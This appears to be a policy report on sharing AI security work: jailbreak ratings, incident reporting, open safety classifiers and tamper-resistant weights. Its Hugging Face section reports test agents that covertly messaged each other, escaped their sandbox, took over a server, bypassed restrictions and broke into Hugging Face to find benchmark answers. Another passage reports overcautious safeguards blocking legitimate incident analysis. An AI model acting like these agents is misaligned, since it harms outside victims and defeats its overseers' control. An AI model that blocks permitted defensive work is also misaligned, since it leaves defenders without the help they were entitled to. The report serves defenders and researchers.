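*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a recent public release from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), presents a common way to rate jailbreaks that get models to help with cyberattacks. Without a shared rating system, two companies can judge the same jailbreak differently, and each can spend its time on minor problems before addressing a serious one.

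Assessors score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four points. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes both ends of each scale.

| Point | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools or models don't offer | The model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
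| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can start a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most influence and can limit the rating whatever the other scores are, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't rate highly, however easy it is to use. Companies should still deal with it through their ordinary rules and security work.

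In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a very similar scale, drafted with its Glasswing partners. It illustrated the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

New open-weight models change the ratings in the same way. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, attackers gained a capable model whose safeguards they could remove. A jailbreak that unlocks only comparable abilities in a closed model should therefore have dropped in the ratings, even though nobody had fixed it. This is sensible for deciding what to repair first. But because the scale measures added risk, ratings can fall while the total danger rises, which is also a weakness of release decisions based on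 marginal risk.

Open-weight developers have less reason to worry about jailbreaks, so the scale is useful to them mainly as a guide to the labs' concerns. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors arrive at similar scores. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the scale before then.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AI agents running on the two models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

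| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff let the test continue | |
| 5–7 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal server, shut it down, add restrictions and resume testing | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
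| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the attack | Agents break into production systems |
| 16 July | | The company announces that it has detected and contained an attack by an AI agent |
| 19 July | Staff detect suspicious activity on the internal network | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the attack and tells Hugging Face | The company learns where the attack came from |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility | |

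OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face through a routine request, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Its investigators had found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so. By then, Hugging Face had been dealing with the attack publicly for four days.

Hugging Face did most of the early work alone. Its monitoring system uses language models to separate real warnings from noise, and several warnings together exposed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then used AI agents to go through the whole log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and reconstruct what had happened.

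Hugging Face first tried closed frontier models for the analysis, which required submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the company, as quoted in The Stack. It switched to Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a capable self-hosted model before an incident, as quoted in SC Media.

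Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's. Anthropic's description of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, from the same month, lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that the safeguards are not meant to block. It adds that the company deliberately set a wide safety margin that also blocks some harmless requests, which seems to be what happened to Hugging Face. A wide margin may be right for anonymous users, but a lab could narrow it for a host whose identity it has already verified.

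OpenAI (2026) reports that it added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack. That puts Hugging Face in a better position for a future attack, but only with OpenAI's models. A host that wants a choice of closed models in an emergency needs to make an arrangement with each lab beforehand. This should be among the easier forms of coordination, because the labs already run such programmes and there are few large hosts.

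A better exchange of warnings might have prevented the attack, but only if OpenAI had recognised the warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The earliest came more than six weeks before the break-in. In late May, agents in a different experiment used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack, but if someone had told Hugging Face, it could have checked for exposed credentials and watched for similar activity.

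The day after its staff discovered that agents had taken over the internal server, OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw the agents had used. Security staff know whom to contact about a product flaw and what to put in the report, but they have no such routine for agents that organise themselves and leave a test environment. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the agents had built a message board.

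OpenAI later helped other developers by publishing a long technical report, working with Hugging Face on Hugging Face's own report, and notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used. It also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis. But that analysis covered only 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reports, so it did not examine why OpenAI had not acted on the earlier warnings.

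### SAFE

Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. Eight days later, the alliance proposed a channel for such cases called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a proposal with four steps. First, an organisation confidentially reports an incident, or a near miss in which an agent tried something dangerous and failed. Analysts then look for the cause in the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use, the monitoring and the people in charge. They promptly notify anyone affected. Finally, they compare cases to find recurring failures and publish recommendations, which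 could include tests, detection rules and model configurations that other organisations can copy.

If SAFE had existed on 27 June, OpenAI could have reported that day's alarm as a near miss. Analysts might have asked which outside services the agents were looking for and warned those services. They could also have told every other lab with a similar test environment to check it. At least one other lab needed that advice. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests it had accidentally left connected to the internet.

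Near misses would probably be the most valuable reports, because nobody else hears of them. The victim of a successful break-in may go public, as Hugging Face did. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that after an agent misuses access, "there's no patch to issue", but other organisations can still learn what the agent did and prepare for it.

SAFE would treat open and closed systems alike, but reports of incidents with open-weight models would have to come from the companies that run them, because the developer can't see most copies of its model. The Alliance's broad membership is useful here because it includes large users of AI, such as Visa and BlackRock, as well as software and security companies.

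SAFE was still a proposal in September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as the current request for comments. It does not appear to have started accepting reports since. When the Alliance published the proposal, its members included Amazon and Microsoft, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. SAFE could run without those three, but it would lack reports of many of the most serious near misses, which happen inside their test environments.

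Confidentiality will be difficult because the second promise, to notify those affected, could reveal who reported an incident. Very few companies test unreleased models on their ability to attack, so a warning that such a test had reached Hugging Face would point to one of those few. Published recommendations could also expose a reporter. The Alliance could delay publication and combine several cases, but it can't delay notifying a victim. It may have to tell reporters that it can protect the details of an incident better than their identity.

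The draft principles also leave legal liability unsettled. They are meant to promote shared learning instead of blame, but they do not change existing legal and contractual duties. A victim could therefore still sue a company that had reported an incident, and a court or regulator might demand the report. The Alliance can promise not to publish a name, but only a change in the law could reliably stop others from using a report against the company that sent it.

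Companies have little incentive to report their own near misses, because they take on a legal and commercial risk while most of the benefit goes to others. The FMF warns in its brief that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss to competitors. It also advises against designing a voluntary exchange in a way that makes taking part accidentally trigger a duty to report to a regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and treats anonymity, near misses and clear legal rules as design choices for a reporting system.

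SAFE could give its most detailed findings only to organisations that contribute reports. That would reward openness but exclude small open-weight developers, who have few incidents to report and may need the findings most. It might be better to start by promising large contributors an early, detailed analysis of their own cases, which would be useful to them even if other companies reported nothing.

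### Flaws in weights that nobody can recall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

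A report on an open-weight model may also have to reach many more people. Others train the model further and publish their versions, which still more people build on, and each version may contain the original flaw. The developer can correct its own release, but the people who made the later versions have to repeat or adapt the fix, and their users have to switch to the corrected versions. Casper and colleagues add that these long chains of modified models make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

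The right response depends on whom the flaw hurts. Some flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone planted in training), hurt the model's own users. Those users want to know about the flaw, so the developer should warn them and publish a corrected version, much as a software maintainer would. Hosts can help by posting a notice on the model's page and on the pages of any models known to derive from it. It makes sense for the developer to keep the flaw secret briefly while preparing a replacement.

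Other flaws help a user hurt somebody else. If a tester finds that a released model gives good instructions for attacking a water plant, ninety days of secrecy would only give the developer time to prepare a fix that attackers will not install. It is more useful to warn the target's defenders, here the plant's operators and equipment makers, and give them time to prepare before any details become public. An exchange for model flaws therefore needs contacts outside the AI industry.

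Jailbreaks of open-weight models are less urgent. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so keeping one more jailbreak secret protects very little. Publishing it can help honest companies that run the model for customers, because they can add a filter for it.

Reports are therefore far more useful before release than after. Casper and colleagues suggest staged release, in which the developer first gives partial access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Outside testers are most useful at that stage, but they need an invitation and someone at the developer with time to read their findings.

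### Testers and their legal protection

Independent researchers uncover many model flaws, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that they still lack a safe and reliable way to report them. One of its authors tested four frontier models with combinations of simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request.

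Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. This improves reporting, but only for that model and that kind of flaw. A technique that works on one company's model may well work on another's, and the finder then has to contact each developer separately. Once one FMF member knows, it could warn the others through the FMF's channel, but independent researchers can't submit reports there.

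Anthropic's draft scale could also discourage researchers from keeping jailbreaks secret. It gives a jailbreak a lower score for discoverability when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which is reasonable because a secret technique is harder for attackers to obtain. But if a company paid researchers according to the final rating, those who kept a technique confidential would earn less than those who let it become public. Rewards should instead depend on what the jailbreak can do.

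Legal protection matters most for tests of hosted models. The tester works through an account on the company's computers, and a serious test can look just like an attack. The company can close the account or even sue. The US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, but that policy doesn't bind the company. It was also written for security research, so a researcher who checks whether a model encourages self-harm may not be able to rely on it.

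A company can remove much of this risk by publicly promising not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, avoid harming others and report privately first. In this promise, usually called a safe harbour, the company should cover the whole range of safety testing and state what happens to an account that its automatic systems suspend by mistake. The promise costs little, and a company can make it without waiting for its competitors.

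People who test open-weight models have fewer of these worries. They run the model on their own hardware, so nobody can cut off their access and they don't risk entering a company's computers without permission. The licence may still restrict some uses, and some test results are dangerous to keep or publish. Their larger problem is finding someone who will act on a report. A neutral coordinator, similar to CERT/CC for software, could accept one report about a flaw and pass it to the developer, the hosts, the makers of derived versions and any closed lab whose models share the flaw. Hugging Face would be a natural partner because it already takes reports about its own security and knows which models descend from which.

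## Shared safety tools and evaluations

Labs and open-source developers already share many safety tools. This is probably because a company can publish a filter or a test program without admitting a mistake, which it usually has to do when it reports an incident, and without giving anyone access to its frontier model.

Developers who build on open models have a greater need for shared safety tools because they have to choose and install their own filters. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a November 2024 meeting about this problem. The paper, which has co-authors from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, found that many tools duplicated each other and often did not work together, which made them more expensive to install.

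| Kind of tool | Examples and their publishers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI), Llama Guard (Meta), Shieldstral (Mistral) | Judges whether a prompt or an answer breaks a policy |
| Test framework | Inspect (UK AISI) | Runs the same tests on different models and scores the results |
| Red-teaming software | Petri (Anthropic), PyRIT (Microsoft), Garak (Nvidia) | Attacks or provokes a model automatically to find its failures |
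| File format | Safetensors (Hugging Face) | Stores weights without any code that could run when someone opens the file |
| Agent software | OpenShell and NOOA (Nvidia) | OpenShell limits what an agent can reach, and NOOA makes its behaviour easier to trace |

### Adding a classifier to an open model

A small company that runs an open model as a homework helper for children could use Shieldstral to screen the conversations. Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026 under a licence that allows free commercial use. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says the model has 3 billion parameters and fits on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Mistral does not offer it as an online service, so the company would have to run it itself.

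Each request contains some context (including how strict to be), one yes/no question, and the text or image to judge. The company might describe its site and ask whether a message contains themes unsuitable for children under ten. Shieldstral assigns a raw value to each of the words "yes" and "no", and a short program turns the two values into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

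Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* gives example scores for whether a message promotes violence. A request for exercises to strengthen the core scores 0.003, and a question about how to hurt someone without being caught scores 0.986. A request for a scary story about monsters that eat people scores 0.531 under a policy for young children. The default threshold of 0.5 would block the story and a threshold of 0.7 would allow it, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how cautious to be.

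To install the filter, the company runs Shieldstral alongside its main model, using a serving program such as vLLM. Its code sends each child's message to Shieldstral first. If the score is below the threshold, the main model writes an answer. Because a harmless question can still get a bad answer, the code then sends the message and answer to Shieldstral together. It shows the answer only if it passes. Otherwise, the child sees a fixed message. Both checks are quick because Shieldstral produces only one word each time.

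A company using Shieldstral can change the policy by rewriting the question. Mistral prepared the model for this by having another language model rewrite safe texts so that they broke one policy but not a very similar one. Shieldstral therefore had to learn to apply the exact wording of a question instead of a fixed list of forbidden topics.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and ROOST

OpenAI's classifier is slower but gives reasons for its decisions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer supplies a written policy and the text to check, and the model applies the policy and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI released it in October 2025 in two sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It is an open version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses on its own products. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for this kind of safety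 reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that the method is useful, because a company is unlikely to use that much computing on a filter that doesn't work.

According to Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI prepared the release of gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that technology companies, philanthropies and universities set up in 2025. ROOST found out what developers needed, tested the model and helped write the instructions. The chat platform Discord was another early tester. ROOST also runs a community in which safety teams compare results and report problems, and has held a hackathon for people building with the model.

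OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) with definitions, criteria and borderline examples. Small developers may find writing such a policy harder than installing the model. OpenAI therefore published ready-made policies for teenagers in March 2026, on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. The homework company could adapt these in an afternoon.

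OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes on only the relevant content. A small company could similarly use Shieldstral for every message and gpt-oss-safeguard only for messages that score near the threshold. Shieldstral would have to check images alone, since gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text.

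Meta's Llama Guard needs less preparation. OpenAI's guide lists it among classifiers with built-in definitions of unsafe content, so developers can use it without writing a policy. Llama Guard is less suitable for unusual rules, such as a ban on investment advice.

### Accuracy and false alarms

The detailed results in Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* support the claim that Shieldstral matches models up to seven times its size, but not Mistral's announcement that it outperforms them. The largest rival tested, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, did better than Shieldstral in 11 of 18 text comparisons, though often by only a point or two. Shieldstral beat Llama Guard 4 in every comparison that included both, scoring 84.1 to 51.0 on ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot. Some of this difference may be because Llama Guard's built-in categories do not match the tests' definitions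 of harm.

Mistral produced all these figures and chose the tests and settings. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard also come from its developer, OpenAI. In those results, the model scored higher than GPT-5's reasoning version on an internal test with several policies at once and slightly lower on ToxicChat.

Mistral's figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 depends heavily on the share of test items that are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of about 92% if half the test items are harmful.

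On the homework site, perhaps one message in a hundred is harmful. Out of 10,000 messages, the same classifier would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and block 495 harmless ones. About 85% of its warnings would be false, and its F1 would be 26%. The error rates are assumptions, but any filter for rare events has this problem. A developer should run a classifier silently on a few thousand real messages before letting it block any. ROOST or AISI could help by publishing false-alarm rates for ordinary conversations, which would be more useful to a small developer than another benchmark score.

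Mistral warns that Shieldstral is less reliable in some languages, with encoded or transliterated text, and with very long documents. On one multilingual test of prompts, it scored 70.3 while Nvidia's classifier scored 86.1. An attacker can also download an open classifier and privately try different wordings until one passes. The same wording may then work on every site that uses the classifier with a similar policy. Developers can make this harder by keeping their policies and thresholds secret, but relying on a popular open classifier still carries some of this risk.

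### Testing a model before release

Test software is especially valuable to open-weight developers, who can't recall a model after release. It can reveal a problem while they can still change the weights, whereas a classifier checks a model already in use.

AISI published Inspect, its open-source test framework, in May 2024. A tester writes the tasks and scoring rules once and can then run them on many models, open or closed. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect and released it in October 2025. In Petri, one model invents situations, plays the user and simulates the tools the tested model can call. A second model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. This method can uncover failures that testers did not think to ask about, but the results depend on the scoring model's judgement.

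Garak and PyRIT, both described in Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, are more like ordinary security tools. Garak scans a model for data leaks, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. PyRIT automates attacks and keeps a record of earlier turns, so an attack can develop over a conversation. Microsoft's newer RAMPART turns a past failure into a test that runs again whenever the software changes. After an incident, a lab could publish such a test, and other developers could check within minutes whether their own systems fail in the same way.

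Evaluation software is easier to share than the most important test questions. Labs usually keep tests on subjects like biological weapons private, because the questions could help an attacker and because a model trained on published answers would get a misleading score. An open-weight developer can therefore install Inspect for free and still lack the tests that matter most for a release decision. A lab or AISI could run its private tests on the developer's model before release and share only the results. This requires more trust than downloading software, but the developer would learn far more from it.

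Attackers can also use red-teaming software. François and colleagues cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which says security professionals broadly agree that open tools help defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers often get such tools anyway. That seems right for Garak and PyRIT, which mostly automate attacks that people could carry out by hand.

### File formats and limits on agents

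Some older formats for storing model weights allow a file to carry hidden code that can infect the computer of anyone who opens it. The Safetensors format removes that danger. It protects even people who have never thought about the problem, which few other safety tools do. Hugging Face has handed the format over to the PyTorch Foundation, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Safetensors only makes the file safe to open, so a model with a backdoor in its weights behaves just as badly in this format as in any other.

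Agents need a different kind of protection, because an agent can delete a database without producing any objectionable text. Nvidia's OpenShell restricts which data and systems an agent can reach, so a blocked connection stays blocked even if someone has tricked the model. This protection is only as good as its settings and the underlying software. OpenAI's agents were also restricted in July, but they got around the restrictions before breaking into Hugging Face.

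Nvidia put NOOA, a research framework for agent harnesses, on GitHub that month. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. NOOA is meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test and audit.

The clearest usage figure is for ADR, an Uber tool that reconstructs what an agent did, from the first prompt to the outcome. Nvidia reported in August that ADR covered more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. These figures are for Uber's own production system and do not measure adoption by other companies or how many attacks ADR has stopped.

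### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) names 37 founding members, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Hugging Face. By 4 August, the Alliance had more than 120 members, among them Amazon and Visa. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced another on 19 October.

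The members have contributed software for most parts of an agent system. Hewlett Packard Enterprise works on SPIFFE/SPIRE, which gives each agent a cryptographic identity so other systems can check which agent is requesting access. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Red Hat's asago connects an organisation's written requirements, such as those from the EU AI Act, to limits on its agents. SpaceXAI published its coding agent, Grok Build, and plans to release the weights of its Grok models.

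Some contributions overlap. Microsoft, Capital One, Cloudflare, Visa and Wiz have each presented their own system for finding vulnerabilities. François and colleagues complained about this kind of duplication before the Alliance existed. Listing members' projects does little to reduce it, so somebody has to compare the tools and persuade their owners to merge some.

On 2 September, the Nvidia-founded Open Secure AI Alliance became a Linux Foundation project. The move was meant to help companies collaborate across vendors and platforms, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). A neutral organisation has a better chance of doing that than Nvidia, since several members compete with it.

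OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not members at the launch, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted. In October, Tech.eu reported that those three and Meta were still not members. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all joined the Linux Foundation's Akrites project in June, so a dislike of the foundation is unlikely to explain their absence. OpenAI and Google also signed the July letter in support of open models. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are not on Nvidia's list of members either, so the Alliance lacks the developers of the strongest open models as well as the strongest closed ones.

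The labs' absence from the Alliance harms tool sharing less than it harms SAFE, the Alliance's proposed exchange of incident reports. OpenAI is not a member, but anyone can use its gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI can use Garak. The Alliance mainly misses out on what the labs have learned from attacks on services with hundreds of millions of users, which would help it decide what to build next.

### Whether the Alliance is symbolic

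At the Open Source Summit in Prague in October 2026, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, responded to the charge that the Alliance was only a symbolic gesture. The questioner doubted that its members would share information with rivals while competing for AI business. Weatherford conceded that companies would always ask whether sharing was in their interest, but said that success depended on the participants and pointed to how many there were. Asked about OpenAI, he replied that several big companies had not signed up and that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds of applicants. Tech.eu does not quote him as saying that OpenAI was among the applicants.

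The number of members is weak evidence, because a company can join without contributing much. Working code is better evidence, but the Alliance can't take credit for Garak, PyRIT or Safetensors, which predate it. Some members build on each other's work. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on OpenShell, and Okta is developing a way for agents in OpenShell to connect securely to business software. But both projects extend an Nvidia product and might have happened without the Alliance, as ordinary partnerships.

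The Alliance also has a political purpose. Weatherford said that Nvidia wanted to "get ahead of this conversation" about AI regulation, and the founding announcement urges governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. A long list of members serves this purpose even if they share no code. But the Alliance was only about three months old in October, which is too early to call it a failure. Over the next year, it would be a good sign if members fixed bugs in each other's tools or gave up their own tool for a shared one.

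### Whom the tools protect

Filters and runtimes around an open-weight model help people who choose to use them, but they do not stop someone determined to misuse the model. A fraudster can download the same open model as the homework company and not install Shieldstral. A safeguard would come with every download only if it were built into the weights.

Optional filters are still worth providing for honest users. Most companies that run open models want to avoid harming their customers, and many lack the staff to build their own protection. But a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model should not count these filters as a safeguard against criminals.

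Companies that run open models for others can extend the protection somewhat. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access instead of running the models themselves. A hosting company can screen every customer's requests, including those from customers who would never install a filter. Screening may deter casual misusers, although determined ones can look for a company that doesn't screen.

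Building screening into the software that runs models could also help many small developers use it. Mistral and OpenAI both recommend vLLM for running their classifiers, and vLLM belongs to the Alliance. If vLLM's developers added a simple screening option that worked with any of the main classifiers, a small company could switch it on without writing its own code. The Alliance could probably protect more people by paying for that work than by adding another classifier to its list.

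## Joint research on making released weights harder to misuse

Researchers who build safeguards into a model's weights want a model that people can adapt to their own work but can't easily adapt to cause serious harm. They call this property tamper resistance and usually measure it by how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them laborious.

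Refusal training does badly by this measure because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. Much of the research therefore tries to keep that knowledge out of the model.

### Filtering the training data

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. If the collection contains nothing about making viruses more dangerous, the model should not learn how to do it. To test this properly, researchers have to train the same model with and without the dangerous text. Several frontier labs have said that they filter their data, but none has published precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

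O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from AISI and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, publicly ran this comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using all the data for one model and filtered versions for the others.

The filter had two stages. The team first used Llama 3.3 70B to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed straight through. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then screened the rest. It used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

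In the stronger of two versions, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms, about 8% of the main collection, including a good deal of harmless biology. In the weaker version, the team used the classifier to filter the higher-quality text for a final stage of training, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to bioweapons work but harmless in itself. A model could get 46% right just by picking the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that never showed them the choices side by side. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, though the authors warn that removing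 so much text might have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

The team then attacked its own models by training them on the biothreat-related documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and they resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

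The filter also remained effective after further training on harmless text. Training on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but the defences added after pretraining quickly stopped working. A filter that lasts through such training is useful to an honest company that adapts an open model for its customers.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these attacks needs about $50 of computer time and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. So someone who has the right text and knows how to train a model can remove the most durable safeguard in the published research very cheaply.

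O'Brien and colleagues think that finding suitable text could become the main bottleneck for attackers, but nobody has measured how good the text would have to be. The WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and the documents are a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material an attacker would need. The attacker would also need enough expertise to recognise that material.

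Maiwald and colleagues, who work at AISI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Oxford and elsewhere, studied a case in which the removed data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. Developers usually release the weights. The team trained versions of one of these models, ESM-2, without viral proteins. At 3 billion parameters, the filtered model was clearly worse than the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but about as good on all others. However, the missing sequences are in public databases, and training on them restored the lost ability for less than $80.

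Recovery took more resources in larger models, so the resources needed might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. The study covers only one family of models, with a single training run for each version, and ESM-2 was never especially good with viruses. Training the model on some families of viruses did little to improve its performance on others, so it may be enough to limit access to data on the most dangerous ones.

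### Where filtering fails

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if that information is supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. An agent with a search engine could look up the missing information itself.

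Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, did prevent this. Combining it with filtering also protected better against several other attacks. But every defence failed when the team both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text.

Casper and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model. That is only partly reassuring, because knowing which paper to look for and understanding it also take skill. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the researchers suspect the same is true of models, though they know of no direct test on large ones.

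Removing only part of the data on a subject also seems to do much less than removing all of it. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, on top of its usual filters for hazardous material. It then compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction, and found no clear difference in biology performance. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on implementation details. Outsiders can't tell which details matter, because developers rarely report how much data they removed.

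Filtering training data works better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for preventing unwanted behaviour. Removing toxic text does not reliably make a model refuse to be toxic, and some models trained this way were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a model needs precise facts, found in a small share of documents, to help with a pathogen, but needs no special knowledge to be rude.

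This is a problem for cybersecurity, where open models are already causing concern. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as hacking and defence. A model trained without text about exploits would probably be little help to a maintainer fixing a security flaw. The best evidence for filtering is therefore in biology, and filtering is much less promising against the kind of misuse that curl and Firefox maintainers face.

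### Training methods that resist tampering

Most attempts to build in resistance to misuse start from a finished model. In "unlearning", the developer trains the model further to remove its knowledge of a chosen subject. Casper and colleagues report that in outside tests, even the best of these methods can be undone within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. The agenda suggests running unlearning for longer, or during pretraining.

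Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried the second idea at EPFL, a Swiss university. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the text, from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made it slightly worse at predicting that text.

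The table shows how much fine-tuning each model then needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The amounts are relative to plain document filtering, which is set to 1.

| Parameters | Filtering plus unlearning afterwards | Filtering single tokens | Filtering plus suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
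| 521 million | 1.4 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.5 | 2.2 | 20.4 |

The safeguard was stronger in larger models, which is the most promising result in this line of research because open-weight developers need safeguards that scale. General ability hardly declined, although ability in biology, the most closely related subject, declined somewhat.

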